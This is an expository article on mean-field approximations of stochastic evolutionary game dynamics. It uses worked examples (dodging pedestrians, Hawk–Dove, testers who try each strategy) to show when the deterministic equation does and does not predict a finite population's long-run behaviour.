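# Mean-field approximations of stochastic strategy dynamics: when the long-run steady state survives and when it does not

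## Random strategy changes and the equation that averages them

Evolutionary game theory studies large groups whose members meet, collect payoffs that depend on what the others do, and occasionally change their strategy. Biologists use it to study competition between types of animal, and economists use it to study how drivers choose routes or how buyers choose between rival technical standards. In these models, chance affects who reconsiders their strategy, whom they meet and whether they switch. Theorists therefore often replace the random change in the population with its expected value, which gives an ordinary differential equation, and use the steady states of that equation to predict the population's long-run behaviour. Whether this prediction is reliable depends on the game, on how players revise their strategies and on the time span considered.

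The mathematics goes back to *Solutions of ordinary differential equations as limits of pure jump Markov processes* (Kurtz, 1970), which studied how such equations arise from processes that move in random jumps. Taylor and Jonker introduced the best-known equation of the field, the replicator equation, in 1978. From 1990, Foster and Young, among others, asked where a population spends its time if the randomness never stops. Mean-field approximation is still in use. For example, *Approximation Properties of Evolutionary Dynamics in Continuous-Time Finite State Space Games* (2026) applies it to players who also have a changing state of their own.

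### A crowd that dodges left or right

Helbing's *A stochastic behavioral model and a 'microscopic' foundation of evolutionary game theory* uses an example simple enough to illustrate all the definitions. Pedestrians walk towards each other, and each has a habit of dodging to the right or to the left. If both dodge to their own right or both to their own left, they pass; otherwise, they have to stop. We assign one point for passing and none for stopping.

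Let N be the number of pedestrians and x the share who dodge right. In general the *population state* is the list of shares of players using each strategy, but with two strategies the single number x is enough. It can be 0, 1/N, 2/N and so on up to 1. Right-dodgers pass smoothly in a fraction x of their encounters and left-dodgers in a fraction 1 − x, so dodging right earns 2x − 1 more points on average than dodging left. This difference is negative when x is below one half.

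Sandholm, in *Stochastic Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, pictures every player with an alarm clock that rings at random moments. Here each clock rings once per unit of time on average, and whoever hears it reconsiders. Two clocks never ring at the same instant, so the pedestrians reconsider one at a time. The *revision rule* gives the probability that a player who reconsiders switches from one strategy to another. Take a version of Helbing's rule with round numbers. A pedestrian who reconsiders switches sides for no reason at all with probability 0.08. In addition, the pedestrian looks at someone at random and, if that person dodges the other way and the other way earns more on average, copies it with a probability of half the payoff difference. When right is the better side, a left-dodger thus switches with probability 0.08 + x(2x − 1)/2, and a right-dodger with probability 0.08. When left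 is better, the roles reverse. (The arithmetic lets people meet themselves, an error that fades as N grows.)

Each switch moves the population state by 1/N. In a population of 100, a share of 0.62 can move to 0.61 or 0.63, or stay at 0.62. The model is a random walk along a row of N + 1 points, with probabilities that depend on the current point.

The equation follows from these odds. At state x, the next clock to ring belongs to a left-dodger with probability 1 − x. Multiply this by the left-dodger's switching probability and the result is up(x), the chance that the next ring moves the state up by 1/N. In the same way down(x) is x times the switching probability of a right-dodger. There are N rings per unit of time and each successful one moves the state by 1/N, so N cancels, and the expected change per unit of time is

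F(x) = up(x) − down(x).

For the pedestrians this works out to

F(x) = (2x − 1) · [x(1 − x)/2 − 0.08].

The differential equation dx/dt = F(x) is the *mean dynamic*, or mean-field equation. Sandholm's general form has the same structure for any number of strategies. A strategy's share grows as players switch to it and shrinks as players leave it. Without the 0.08, the pedestrian equation is the replicator equation at half speed. In the replicator equation, a strategy's share grows in proportion to its payoff minus the average payoff. Other revision rules give other equations for the same game.

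A *rest point* is a population state x where F(x) = 0, so the mean dynamic does not move. The pedestrian example has three, at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. The rest points at 0.2 and 0.8 are stable because the equation leads back to them from nearby states. The even split is unstable because F is positive just above 0.5 and negative just below it, so any small lead grows.

The law of large numbers is the reason to trust the equation. In a large population, many players reconsider during a short interval, all facing nearly the same odds, so their individual luck mostly cancels. Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Sandholm (2024) attach three conditions in *Mean Dynamics*, a chapter of their textbook on simulating such games: a finite stretch of time, a large number of players, and a low probability that any one player revises in a given tick of the simulation. The time condition causes most of the trouble in the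 long run, and the theorems of Kurtz and of Benaïm and Weibull are also limited to finite stretches of time.

### The average of F and F of the average

Write X for the random population state at some moment and E[X] for its expected value. If X happens to be x, the expected change per unit of time is F(x). Averaging over all the values X might have gives

dE[X]/dt = E[F(X)],

and this is exact for every population size. The mean dynamic is a different equation. Anyone who takes its solution for the average state has put F(E[X]) where E[F(X)] belongs, and the two are equal for every distribution of X only if F is linear. In games it seldom is. Payoffs depend on the shares, and under imitation the shares multiply the payoff differences again, which makes the pedestrian F a cubic.

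Gast (2019), in *Mean field approximation for (relatively) small populations*, has an even smaller example, about news in place of a game. People who have not heard the news learn it at rate 1 + x, where x is the informed share, and informed people go out of date at rate 1. Then F(x) = (1 − x)(1 + x) − x = 1 − x − x², and the exact equation for the average is

dE[X]/dt = 1 − E[X] − E[X²].

The equation for E[X] cannot be solved by itself because it contains the unknown E[X²]. The equation for E[X²] contains E[X³], and so on without end. The mean-field equation avoids this problem by replacing E[X²] with E[X]², which amounts to assuming that X has no variance.

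The size of the error comes from a Taylor expansion. With m = E[X],

F(X) ≈ F(m) + F′(m)(X − m) + ½F″(m)(X − m)².

On averaging, the middle term drops out, since deviations above and below the mean cancel, and what remains is

E[F(X)] ≈ F(m) + ½F″(m) · Var(X).

So the gap is about half the curvature of F times the variance of the population state. Helbing gives the same correction for many strategies, with covariances in place of the single variance. For pedestrians near the rest point 0.8, F″ is −1.8, so the fluctuations pull the average back towards an even split at a speed of about 0.9 times the variance.

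Gast and Van Houdt (2018), in *A Refined Mean Field Approximation*, worked out how this affects the long-run average when every solution of the equation converges exponentially fast to the same rest point x*. With a single variable, let a = −F′(x*), the speed at which small deviations die out, and let Q = up(x*) + down(x*), the overall rate of switching. The long-run variance is then about Q/(2aN), and the long-run mean differs from x* by about F″(x*)/(2a) times that variance. In the news example, x* is 0.618, a is 2.236 and Q is 1.236, so the mean is about 0.618 − 0.124/N. For ten people that gives 0.606, as does solving the ten-person model exactly. Ying (2026), in *Second-Order Steady-State Approximation of Heterogeneous Mean-Field Models*, extended this kind of correction to populations whose members all differ from one another.

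An error that shrinks like 1/N is acceptable when N is large. But the method requires a single rest point that attracts all trajectories, and the pedestrian model has two stable rest points.

### Three places where an average can slip in

Besides replacing the random *population state* with its mean, people make other substitutions in these models, and these can change the answer even when N is very large.

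The pedestrian model also contains an earlier averaging step, inside the revision rule. The pedestrians compared the expected payoffs of the two sides, though a real pedestrian might remember only the last encounter. Izquierdo and colleagues show that this can matter a great deal, using a game in which two players who both choose A get 1 each, two who both choose B get 2 each, and a mismatch pays nothing. Suppose that players who reconsider adopt whichever strategy pays best, with ties broken by a coin toss. If they judge by expected payoffs, B dies out whenever fewer than a third of the population start with it. If they try each strategy once, against a random opponent each time, B takes over from any positive starting share. Each equation is the correct large-population limit for its own rule, so adding players does not remove the difference. Under another rule, players copy someone who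 did better with a probability proportional to the payoff difference. Realised and expected payoffs then lead to the same equation, because the net flow between two strategies is linear in the payoffs.

An average can also replace the learning step of a single player. Two people who play the same game repeatedly may each hold a probability of choosing one strategy and adjust it slightly after every round, depending on how the round went. The adjustment is random because it depends on what both players happened to choose. Replacing it with its expected value gives a differential equation for the two probabilities. With only two players, the randomness can't average out across a large population. Small steps make the equation accurate by letting the randomness average out over many rounds instead.

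### Two meanings of "steady state"

A steady state of the equation is a rest point. The random process does not come to rest, because pedestrians at x = 0.8 keep switching and the share keeps moving. Its counterpart to a steady state is the *stationary distribution*, a probability distribution over population states that stays the same over time once the process has reached it. If the process can get from every state to every other, as it can when players occasionally switch for no reason, it has exactly one stationary distribution. That distribution then also gives the share of time the process spends in each state in the long run, wherever it began.

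With two strategies the calculation is easy. In the long run the process must step from x to x + 1/N as often as it steps back, so the time spent at x multiplied by up(x) equals the time spent at x + 1/N multiplied by down(x + 1/N). This gives the ratio of the times spent at neighbouring states, and multiplying these ratios along the row gives the ratio for any two states.

With ten pedestrians, the most common state is an even split, which occurs about 12 percent of the time. This is the unstable one of the three rest points, where the equation would never settle. An 8–2 split in favour of the right occurs about 10 percent of the time. With 100 pedestrians, an 80–20 split is about 23 times as common as an even one, and the crowd keeps to one side for a long while before drifting across the middle and keeping to the other. With 1,000 pedestrians, the factor is above 10¹⁵. The crowd is still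 certain to switch sides eventually, but the wait is too long for anyone to observe it.

In all three crowds the long-run mean of x is exactly one half, by symmetry. That number is useless as a description of a crowd of 1,000, and correcting for the curvature of F doesn't help, because F″ is zero there. Helbing proposes calculating the variance along with the mean. In this pedestrian model, the plain equation for the mean fails once the variance exceeds 4 percent of the squared mean. The corrected equation is useless beyond 12 percent, where the distribution has split into separate peaks. For the crowd of 100, the variance reaches about 32 percent of the squared mean in the long run.

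Without the 8 percent of switches that are random, a crowd in which everyone dodges right stays that way, because there is nobody to copy who does anything else. The states 0 and 1 are now *absorbing states*, which the process cannot leave. An exactly even split is also absorbing, because neither side earns more and so nobody has a reason to copy. From any other state, the side with the lead gains until everyone dodges that way. The process no longer has a single stationary distribution, because putting all the probability on any one absorbing state gives a stationary distribution.

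The equation's rest points can agree with the long-run behaviour of the process. In the news example, there is one stable rest point, and the stationary distribution concentrates around it as N grows. In other games, the equation settles at a mixture of strategies, but the random process without experimentation must eventually lose one of them. The process then stays near the mixture for a long time before it is absorbed.

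When there are several stable rest points, the process may select among them. Sandholm and Staudigl (2018) point out in *Sample Path Large Deviations for Stochastic Evolutionary Game Dynamics* that if players always have some chance of trying every action, the process stays near each stable state only temporarily, and the stationary distribution typically concentrates near one of them. The pedestrians are an exception because their two sides are mirror images. Sandholm's survey has a 100-player coordination game in which changing the revision rule, with payoffs and population size fixed, changes which state is selected.

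The equation may also cycle instead of settling, and Gast gives an example in which the approximation fails when this happens. Finally, chance can shift the average away from the rest point, as it did by about 0.012 in the example of the ten people and their news, or reverse the direction of motion. Traulsen, Claussen and Hauert (2005), in *Coevolutionary Dynamics*, found such a reversal in a game whose strategies beat each other in a cycle. Under one of their two revision rules, a large population moves on average towards an even mixture, while one below a critical size moves away from it, towards the loss of a strategy.

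## Average payoffs in place of realised ones: Hawk–Dove played once

In the coordination game, players who judged by the realised payoffs of single encounters could end up at a different outcome from players who judged by expected payoffs. In Hawk–Dove, judging by realised payoffs instead of expected ones shifts a stable mixture of strategies.

### One game, two rest points

Hawk–Dove began as a model of animals contesting a prize, and economists also use it for bargaining. The prize is worth V. When a Hawk meets a Dove, the Hawk gets V and the Dove gets 0. Two Doves share the prize and get V/2 each. Two Hawks fight, at a cost C > V, and get (V − C)/2 each. We assume for now that the Hawks split both the prize and the injuries equally, so each actually receives this payoff.

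Let x be the share of Hawks. A Hawk's expected payoff is (1 − x)V + x(V − C)/2 and a Dove's is (1 − x)V/2. The difference is (V − Cx)/2, which is zero when x = V/C.

Now let each player have one match against a random opponent. A player who reconsiders looks at someone else, who has had a separate match, and compares the two results. Under *proportional imitation*, the player copies a more successful person with a probability equal to the payoff gap divided by the largest gap possible, here (V + C)/2. Write D for a Hawk's realised payoff minus a Dove's. Doves turn into Hawks in proportion to the positive values of D, and Hawks turn into Doves in proportion to the negative ones. Subtracting the two flows leaves the plain average of D, so

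dx/dt = x(1 − x)(V − Cx)/(V + C).

This is the replicator equation multiplied by a positive constant, with its stable rest point at V/C. It no longer includes the randomness of single matches.

Suppose instead that players copy anyone who did better, however small the gap. A Hawk who met a Dove has V, which beats both of the payoffs a Dove can have. A Hawk who met a Hawk has a negative payoff, which loses to both. So a Hawk is ahead exactly when it met a Dove, with probability 1 − x, and the equation becomes

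dx/dt = x(1 − x)(1 − 2x).

Under copy-if-better, the stable rest point is 50 percent Hawks, whatever C is. With V = 1 and C = 4, proportional imitation leads to 25 percent Hawks and an average payoff of 0.375, while copy-if-better leads to 50 percent Hawks and an average payoff of 0. At 50 percent, Hawks earn half a point less on average than Doves, but their share stays the same.

### Why the average does not pass through

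At 25 percent Hawks, the expected payoffs are equal. But the Hawk is ahead by 0.5 or 1 point in three comparisons out of four, and behind by 1.5 or 2 in the fourth. Proportional imitators respond to the size of the gaps, which cancel on average. Copy-if-better players respond only to who is ahead, so the share of Hawks rises. If these players compared expected payoffs, they would switch towards Hawk below 25 percent and away from it above, and the rest point would stay at V/C. The rest point therefore moves only when payoffs are random and the imitation rule is nonlinear.

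If a revision rule turns a payoff difference D into a switching probability r(D), the population moves according to E[r(D)]. Using expected payoffs instead gives r(E[D]). The two agree for every distribution of D only when r is linear, or when the opposing flows combine into a linear function of D, as under proportional imitation. Replacing the first with the second is the same error as writing F(E[X]) for E[F(X)], except that the random quantity is now one player's payoff, whose variance does not shrink as the population grows.

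Many models use an S-shaped rule between these two extremes, in which the player copies the other person with probability 1/(1 + e^(−βΔ)). Here Δ is the other person's payoff minus the player's own, and β measures how sensitive players are to payoffs. The curve is nearly straight over the range of possible payoffs when β is small, and nearly a step when β is large. In the example with V = 1, C = 4 and one match each, the Hawk share at the rest point is 0.25 when β is close to zero, 0.30 at β = 1, 0.38 at β = 2 and just under 0.50 at β = 10.

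Woelfing and Traulsen (2009), in *Stochastic sampling of interaction partners versus deterministic payoff assignment*, reached the same conclusion for well-mixed populations in general. In their model, each individual gets its payoff from a single interaction. They showed analytically that under weak selection, when payoffs only slightly influence who copies whom, this model is identical to the usual one, in which everyone interacts with the whole population. Under strong selection the two models differ, including in the probability that one strategy takes over the whole population (fixation).

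Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco (2007), in *Stochastic Payoff Evaluation Increases the Temperature of Selection*, gave individuals a random number of interactions, so that two players of the same strategy could again have different payoffs. This noise makes players respond to a true advantage as if they were less sensitive to it. The "temperature" in the title is a term from physics, and a higher temperature corresponds to a lower β. Traulsen and colleagues derived a simple mean-field approximation for this average effect and then computed corrections to it.

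The Hawk–Dove rest point shifts because Hawk payoffs are skewed, with frequent small advantages and rare large losses. Randomness alone would not move it, because if D were distributed symmetrically around its average, a Hawk would be ahead as often as behind at x = V/C, and the share of Hawks would stay there.

### Players who test every strategy

The players in *Games with Procedurally Rational Players* (Osborne and Rubinstein, 1998) do not imitate. They use the one-trial test from the coordination game, trying every strategy once and adopting the one with the highest payoff. Osborne and Rubinstein compare them to a newcomer in town who drives each route to work once and then sticks to the best. In equilibrium, the probability that a strategy does best in this test equals its share in the population. In Hawk–Dove, Hawk does best if its trial was against a Dove, so testers choose Hawk with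 probability 1 − x and the equilibrium share of Hawks is again one half.

With one trial per strategy, only the order of the payoffs matters. In one of Osborne and Rubinstein's examples, strategy A earns 2 against A and 4 against B, and strategy B earns 3 against A and 1 against B. In the testing equilibrium, 62 percent of players choose A, whereas expected payoffs are equal when 75 percent do. If the payoff of 4 rises to 10, the point of equal expected payoffs moves to 90 percent, but the testing equilibrium stays at 62 percent because the order of the payoffs is unchanged.

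Testers can even keep playing a strategy that does worse than another against every possible opponent. Osborne and Rubinstein describe two people who each own two books, value their own at 1 apiece and the other person's at 3, and decide separately how many to give away. Each gift lowers the giver's payoff by 1 and has no effect on how many books the giver receives. In one equilibrium, nobody gives. In another, about 52 percent of players give nothing, 28 percent give one book and 20 percent give both, because a player who tested giving may have drawn a generous partner.

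Osborne and Rubinstein's most dramatic case is the centipede game, in which two players take turns and either may stop the game at any turn. Stopping is better than being stopped one move later, so by the usual reasoning the first player stops immediately. Suppose a player has T chances to stop. A tester chooses to stop at once only if each of the T alternative plans was tried against an opponent who stopped at the first opportunity. This becomes less likely as the game gets longer, and the equilibrium probability of stopping at once goes to zero. Osborne and Rubinstein add that this only makes sense if the players don't understand the structure of the game, since otherwise they could work out that some of their trials are uninformative.

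An equilibrium of this kind is static. Sethi, in *Stability of Equilibria in Games with Procedurally Rational Players*, formalised the process behind it, which makes it possible to study which equilibria a population would reach. Sandholm, Izquierdo and Izquierdo later generalised that process to what the field now calls *best experienced payoff dynamics*. The share of a strategy changes at a rate equal to its probability of winning the test minus its current share. For Hawk–Dove with one trial each, this is dx/dt = (1 − x) − x. Unlike imitation, testing can bring back a strategy that nobody plays.

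### How many matches are enough

A player who averages payoffs over many matches compares something close to expected payoffs, by the law of large numbers. Osborne and Rubinstein proved a version of this for testers who try each strategy K times. If the game has a single Nash equilibrium (a mix of strategies from which nobody can gain on average by deviating), the testing equilibria converge to it as K grows. In one-population Hawk–Dove, the only symmetric Nash equilibrium is for each player to play Hawk with probability V/C.

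The table gives the stable share of Hawks for V = 1 and C = 4, where expected payoffs predict 0.25. When two payoffs tie, copiers keep their current strategy and testers choose Dove.

| Matches behind each payoff | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy someone who did better | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| Test both strategies, keep the better | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.28 |

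The steady-state share of Hawks varies irregularly with the number of matches averaged because a handful of matches can produce only a few different averages. Copiers get close to 0.25 with about ten matches, while testers are still off with a hundred. At 25 percent Hawks the two strategies are equally good, so close to half of all testers pick Hawk however many matches they try. The share of Hawks therefore rises until Hawk does worse in enough tests for the share to match the fraction of testers who pick it. Among copiers, the share stays steady when each strategy wins half the comparisons.

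More trials can also move a population away from the prediction before they bring it back. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, defection pays more than cooperation against any given opponent, though two cooperators do better than two defectors. In *Instability of Defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma Under Best Experienced Payoff Dynamics*, Arigapudi, Heller and Milchtaich (2020) found that universal defection is globally stable when players test each action once. When players test each action more than once and the gains from defection are not too large, there is a globally stable state in which they cooperate with probability between 28 and 50 percent.

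When only a small share x of the population cooperates, a tester who tries cooperation once meets a cooperator with probability x, and usually prefers cooperation after doing so. Testers therefore take up cooperation slightly less often than other cooperators drop it, because some testers also meet a cooperator when they try defection. With two trials, the chance of meeting at least one cooperator is about 2x, so cooperation grows if one good result outweighs one bad one.

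In a version of Hawk–Dove with two separate populations, such as buyers and sellers, testing can change the kind of outcome as well as the proportions of Hawk and Dove. Under any rule by which the strategy with the higher payoff always spreads, almost every starting point leads to one side playing only Hawk and the other only Dove. Arigapudi, Heller and Schreiber (2021), in *Sampling Dynamics and Stable Mixing in Hawk–Dove Games*, instead had players test both strategies, and calculated the outcome for ten values of V/C and 36 distributions of the number of trials per player. In about 40 percent of the cases, all or almost all starting points led to a state in which both sides play the same mix of Hawk and Dove. In about half, the one-sided outcome remained. When V is nearly as large as C and everyone uses the same number of trials, the mixed state is stable with two to nineteen trials and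 unstable with twenty or more.

Experiments have not yet settled which description fits people playing this game. In two laboratory studies that Arigapudi and colleagues review, from 2011 and 2016, one side ended up playing Hawk and the other Dove, but both studies showed participants the exact expected payoff of each action. Arigapudi and colleagues predict that participants who see only their own opponent's behaviour would often end up at the mixed state instead. In other two-action games whose only equilibrium is mixed, Selten and Chmura found in 2008 that testing equilibria predicted behaviour better than Nash equilibrium.

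In some settings, remembering two payoffs instead of one removes most of the difference between the results under realised and expected payoffs. Glynatsi, McAvoy and Hilbe (2023), in *Evolution of reciprocity with limited payoff memory*, simulated players who meet for many rounds and can pay a cost c in each round to give their partner a benefit b. Players copied one another by the S-shaped rule, comparing either their expected payoffs over all rounds and partners or only their payoffs from the last round. With b three times c, the cooperation rate was 52 percent under expected payoffs and 37 percent under last-round payoffs. With b ten times c, the rates were 98 and 51 percent.

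Their explanation follows the same logic as Hawk–Dove. Take a population of cooperators who forgive a defection with probability q, and add one player who always defects. If the game lasts long, the cooperators get b − c per round and the defector gets b in a fraction q of the rounds. Under expected payoffs, cooperation survives as long as q is below 1 − c/b, which is 0.9 when b is ten times c. If players compare only the last round and respond strongly to payoffs, the defector comes out ahead whenever its partner has just cooperated, so cooperation needs q below one half, however large b is. If players remember two payoffs and b is more than twice c, the defector is ahead only when its partner cooperated both times, so cooperation needs q² < 1/2, or q below 0.71. In the simulations, cooperation with two remembered payoffs was already close to the level under expected payoffs. Glynatsi and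 colleagues conclude that models with expected payoffs are often a useful approximation.

### A wrong equation rather than a wrong method

Arguably, none of this is a failure of mean-field methods, since the rest point at one half also came from a mean dynamic. Benaïm and Weibull (2003), in *Deterministic Approximation of Stochastic Evolution in Games*, build their equation from switching probabilities, as in the pedestrian example, and their derivation does not require those probabilities to depend on average payoffs. If players respond to single matches, the modeller can calculate the switching probability for each possible match and take the expectation.

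The simulations in *Mean Dynamics* support this. They cover six revision rules in the same coordination game as before, each with realised and with expected payoffs, in a population of 1,000. In all twelve cases the simulated population closely follows the equation for its version of the rule, even when the two versions have different equations. Under copy-if-better, for example, the better convention needs a starting share above one third to win if players compare expected payoffs, and above 38 percent if they compare single results.

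The error therefore comes from the choice of equation, and a modeller can avoid it, but only with more information than the payoff table contains. The correct expectation depends on the whole distribution of payoffs. If testers try each of n strategies once, it is a sum over nⁿ combinations of opponents.

It also depends on details that a verbal description of a model easily leaves out. One, discussed by Hauert and Miȩkisz (2018) in *Effects of sampling interaction partners and competitors in evolutionary games*, is whether the players who compare payoffs have also played against each other. In Hawk–Dove, if players compare themselves only with the opponent they have just met, every mixed pair consists of a Hawk with V and a Dove with 0, so only Doves switch strategy. Hawks then take over the population, even under proportional imitation, and everyone ends up with a negative payoff.

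The Hawk–Dove payoffs also contain an average. Suppose that one of two fighting Hawks wins V and the other loses C, so that (V − C)/2 is only the mean of the two results. A Hawk's single result then beats a Dove's whenever the Hawk met a Dove or won its fight, which has probability 1 − x/2. Since this is more than one half for every x below 1, Hawks take over under copy-if-better, whereas the version with split injuries led to an equal mixture of Hawks and Doves.

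The calculations above give every player a fresh match before each comparison. If players instead keep an old payoff until they next reconsider, they may have earned it when the share of Hawks was different. The current share alone then no longer determines what happens next, and the equation must track how many Hawks and Doves hold each payoff. The calculations also rely on luck being independent from player to player. A shock that hits everyone's payoff together does not average out, however many players there are.

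## What the limit theorems guarantee about the long run

Even the correct mean dynamic for a revision rule describes an infinitely large population. Several theorems show how closely a finite population follows it. The result is simple over a fixed period, but over the long run it depends on the shape of the solutions and the kind of randomness.

### A fixed stretch of time

Kurtz's theorem has three conditions, which *Approximation Properties of Evolutionary Dynamics in Continuous-Time Finite State Space Games* states in a form suited to games. First, as N grows, the expected change per unit of time must approach a Lipschitz continuous function F, meaning that F differs between two states by at most a constant Λ times the distance between them. Second, the expected total distance that the population state travels per unit of time must stay bounded. Third, the part of that distance due to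 jumps above a certain size must vanish in the limit, even as that size shrinks to zero. Then, for any fixed time T and any margin ε, the probability that the population state stays within ε of the equation's solution up to time T approaches one. The pedestrians meet these conditions, since there are N rings per unit of time and each moves the share by at most 1/N.

This version of the theorem has no rate of convergence. Benaïm and Weibull supplied one for a model in which one randomly drawn player reconsiders every 1/N units of time. For large enough N,

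Pr(largest deviation up to time T ≥ ε) ≤ 2m · exp(−ε²cN).

The deviation is the largest gap between any strategy's actual and predicted shares. With a single population, m is the number of strategies minus one. The constant c doesn't depend on N, but it depends on T in a way the proof shows.

Each revision changes the population state by F/N on average, plus a random error with mean zero. Up to time T there are NT such errors, and they mostly cancel. The probability that their running total ever exceeds α is at most 2m · exp(−α²N/(2ΓT)), where Γ = (√2 + max|F|)² limits the size of a single error. But an early error also changes the state at which the players make their later choices, so a gap can feed on itself. By Grönwall's inequality, a standard result about differential equations, the gap at time T is at most e^(ΛT) times the accumulated error, apart from a term that vanishes as N grows.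 To keep the gap below ε, it is enough that the accumulated error stays below ½ε · e^(−ΛT). Substituting this for α gives

c = e^(−2ΛT) / (8ΓT).

With Λ = 1, going from T = 1 to T = 10 divides c by 10 · e¹⁸, or about 6.6 × 10⁸, so the population has to be that many times larger for the same guarantee. For any given population, the bound exceeds one if T is long enough and is then uninformative.

For the pedestrians, Λ is 0.66 and Γ is about 2.3. To guarantee with 99 percent certainty that the share of right-dodgers stays within 0.1 of the equation, the bound requires about 37,000 pedestrians for T = 1 and about 53 billion for T = 10. Crowds in this model stay much closer to the equation than the bound implies. The bound is derived as if every gap between the crowd and the equation grew at the fastest rate found anywhere, but near the rest point at 0.8 gaps shrink at a rate of 0.18 per unit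 of time. A crowd of 37,000 fluctuates around that rest point with a standard deviation of only about 0.003.

### Leaving an attractor

An *attractor* is a closed set of states that the mean dynamic never leaves and that it approaches from everywhere nearby. Its *basin of attraction* is the set of states from which the mean dynamic approaches it. The pedestrian equation has an attractor at 0.2, whose basin is the states below one half, and another at 0.8, whose basin is the states above one half.

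Because the equation pulls the population back towards an attractor, Benaïm and Weibull could restart the clock after every unit of time. They choose a region around the attractor such that every solution starting in the region is inside it one unit of time later, at least some distance δ from the edge. To escape, the process must stray from the equation by δ during at least one of these units. The probability of this in any single unit is at most 2m · exp(−δ²cN), where c now takes its value for T = 1. Adding up the probabilities over many units shows that the expected time until escape is at least

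e^(γN)/(4m) − 1, with γ = δ²c.

The waiting time therefore grows at least exponentially with the population, although γ can be far too small to give a useful estimate. For the region where more than 60 percent dodge right, a solution that starts at 0.6 reaches only about 0.608 after one unit of time. This makes δ about 0.008, and the guaranteed waiting time exceeds one unit only for crowds above two million. By the exact calculation, the wait is already too long to observe in a crowd of 1,000.

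A population stays near an unstable rest point for much less time. If the process starts a fixed distance away from the rest point, the time it takes to leave the surrounding area stays bounded as N grows. If it starts exactly at the rest point, the time grows without limit, because the equation's solution would stay there forever, but it grows slowly. In the pedestrian model, deviations from an even split grow at a rate of 0.09, and chance produces an initial deviation of roughly 1/√N. A crowd a thousand times larger therefore takes only about 38 units of time longer to move away from the even split.

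### What stationary distributions converge to

The bound applies to a fixed time horizon T as the population grows. The stationary distribution involves the opposite order of limits, in which time goes to infinity for each population size and then the population grows. The two orders can give different predictions because a process that stays near an attractor for an exponentially long time still leaves it eventually.

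The finite-time approximation still constrains the stationary distribution. If the process starts from its stationary distribution, its distribution is by definition the same after any fixed time t. When N is large, the process moves almost exactly as the mean dynamic does over that time. So in the limit, the distribution must stay the same when the mean dynamic moves every state forward by t. Such a distribution is called *invariant*. Benaïm and Le Boudec (2011), in *On Mean Field Convergence and Stationary Regime*, proved that every limit of stationary distributions is invariant. Their proof requires convergence to the mean dynamic only at each fixed time, so Kurtz's theorem is more than enough.

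If every solution converges to the same rest point, the only invariant distribution puts all its probability on that point, because any probability elsewhere would move towards the rest point and change the distribution. The stationary distribution of a large population is then concentrated near the rest point, as in the example of people and their news. *Asymptotics of the Invariant Measure in Mean Field Models with Jumps* (2011) gives the same conclusion for large systems of interacting particles, such as the transmitters in a network.

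The condition can also hold for a set of states instead of a single point. Park, Martins and Shamma (2019), in *Payoff Dynamics Model and Evolutionary Dynamics Model*, cite two theorems from Sandholm's textbook by which the stationary distribution concentrates near a globally stable set. To show that a set is globally stable, theorists usually look for a Lyapunov function, a quantity that keeps falling along every solution until the solution reaches the set. They have found such functions for widely used revision rules in potential games, where a single function describes all players' incentives, and in contractive games, where players who switch together never improve the payoff of their new strategy relative to that of the one they left.

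A unique rest point does not guarantee that the mean-field approximation holds in the long run. Engineers who study Wi-Fi networks often assume that the stations behave independently, then solve an equation for the network's steady state. Cho, Le Boudec and Jiang (2011), in *On the Asymptotic Validity of the Decoupling Assumption*, found a case in which that equation has a unique solution but the assumption still fails in the long run, however many stations there are. One way this can happen is that the rest point is unstable and solutions of the mean-field equation settle into a cycle around it. There are then at least two invariant distributions, one with all its probability on the rest point and one that spreads the probability around the cycle in proportion to the time a solution spends in each part. Mixtures of the two are also invariant. Le Boudec (2010), in *The Stationary Behaviour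 of Fluid Limits of Reversible Processes*, describes an example from 2008 in which the stationary distribution converges to the one on the cycle.

Benaïm and Weibull defined the *minimal centre of attraction* as the smallest closed set that contains all the probability of every invariant distribution of the equation. It includes every rest point and every cycle. They proved that a large population almost surely spends almost all of its time near this set in the long run. For the pedestrians, the set consists of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, so the theorem does not rule out that a large crowd spends most of its time evenly split. The theorem also covers populations that only imitate. States in which everyone plays the same strategy are rest points under imitation, so the theorem still holds after chance has eliminated a strategy, even if the equation has settled at a mixture.

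Benaïm and Weibull obtained a sharper result for the time before the process leaves the neighbourhood of a particular attractor. During that time, a large population is almost always near the part of the minimal centre that lies in the attractor. This part can be much smaller than the attractor. In the pedestrian equation, for instance, the interval from 0.2 to 0.8 is also an attractor, but only its three rest points belong to the minimal centre.

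### Reversible processes

There is no need to search for cycles or check stability if the process is *reversible*, meaning that in its stationary distribution it moves from any state to any other as often as it moves back. Le Boudec proved that the stationary distributions of reversible processes can converge only to distributions concentrated on the rest points of the mean dynamic. If there is a single rest point, they converge to it.

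The proof uses the fact that the limit is reversible too. Suppose the equation carries a state y₀ to y₁ in some period, and y₁ to a third state y₂ in the next period of the same length. If there were any probability near y₀, it would flow to y₁, and by reversibility an equal amount would flow from y₁ back to y₀. But the equation sends everything near y₁ toward y₂. So the limit has no probability near y₀, or near any other state that moves.

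Every model with two strategies is reversible if players switch one at a time and the process can get from every state to every other. That is why the earlier calculation for the pedestrians only had to compare neighbouring states. With more strategies, a model is reversible only under special conditions, because the population can circulate through the states in one direction. Under the logit choice rule, a player picks each strategy with a probability proportional to the exponential of the product of its payoff and a sensitivity parameter. This rule makes the process reversible in potential games if players take into account how their own switch changes the payoffs.

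Le Boudec's example is a model of people who move between city squares and are more likely to leave a square where there are few others to chat with. Earlier work had studied only the model's rest points to find out when a crowd gathers in one square. In general, studying only the rest points can miss the long-run behaviour, but Le Boudec justified the approach here by showing that the model is reversible.

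### Choosing among several attractors

The pedestrian equation has infinitely many invariant distributions, since any division of the probability among 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 is invariant. Which one is the limit depends on how likely the process is to move between the attractors, and the mean dynamic alone doesn't contain that information.

Benaïm and Weibull assume here that a player who reconsiders always has some chance of switching to any other strategy, which makes the stationary distribution unique. They assign a cost to every path the population state could take, such that a large population follows the path with a probability of roughly exp(−N × cost). If J is the direction of a single random jump (+1, −1 or 0 for the pedestrians), then moving with velocity v at state x costs

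L(x, v) = the largest value over all u of [u·v − ln E(e^(u·J))]

per unit of time, and the cost of a path is the total of L along it. It is zero if the path follows the mean dynamic. The more luck a path requires, the more it costs, and moves that can't happen cost infinitely much. With two strategies, the costs agree with the earlier method of multiplying ratios along the row of states.

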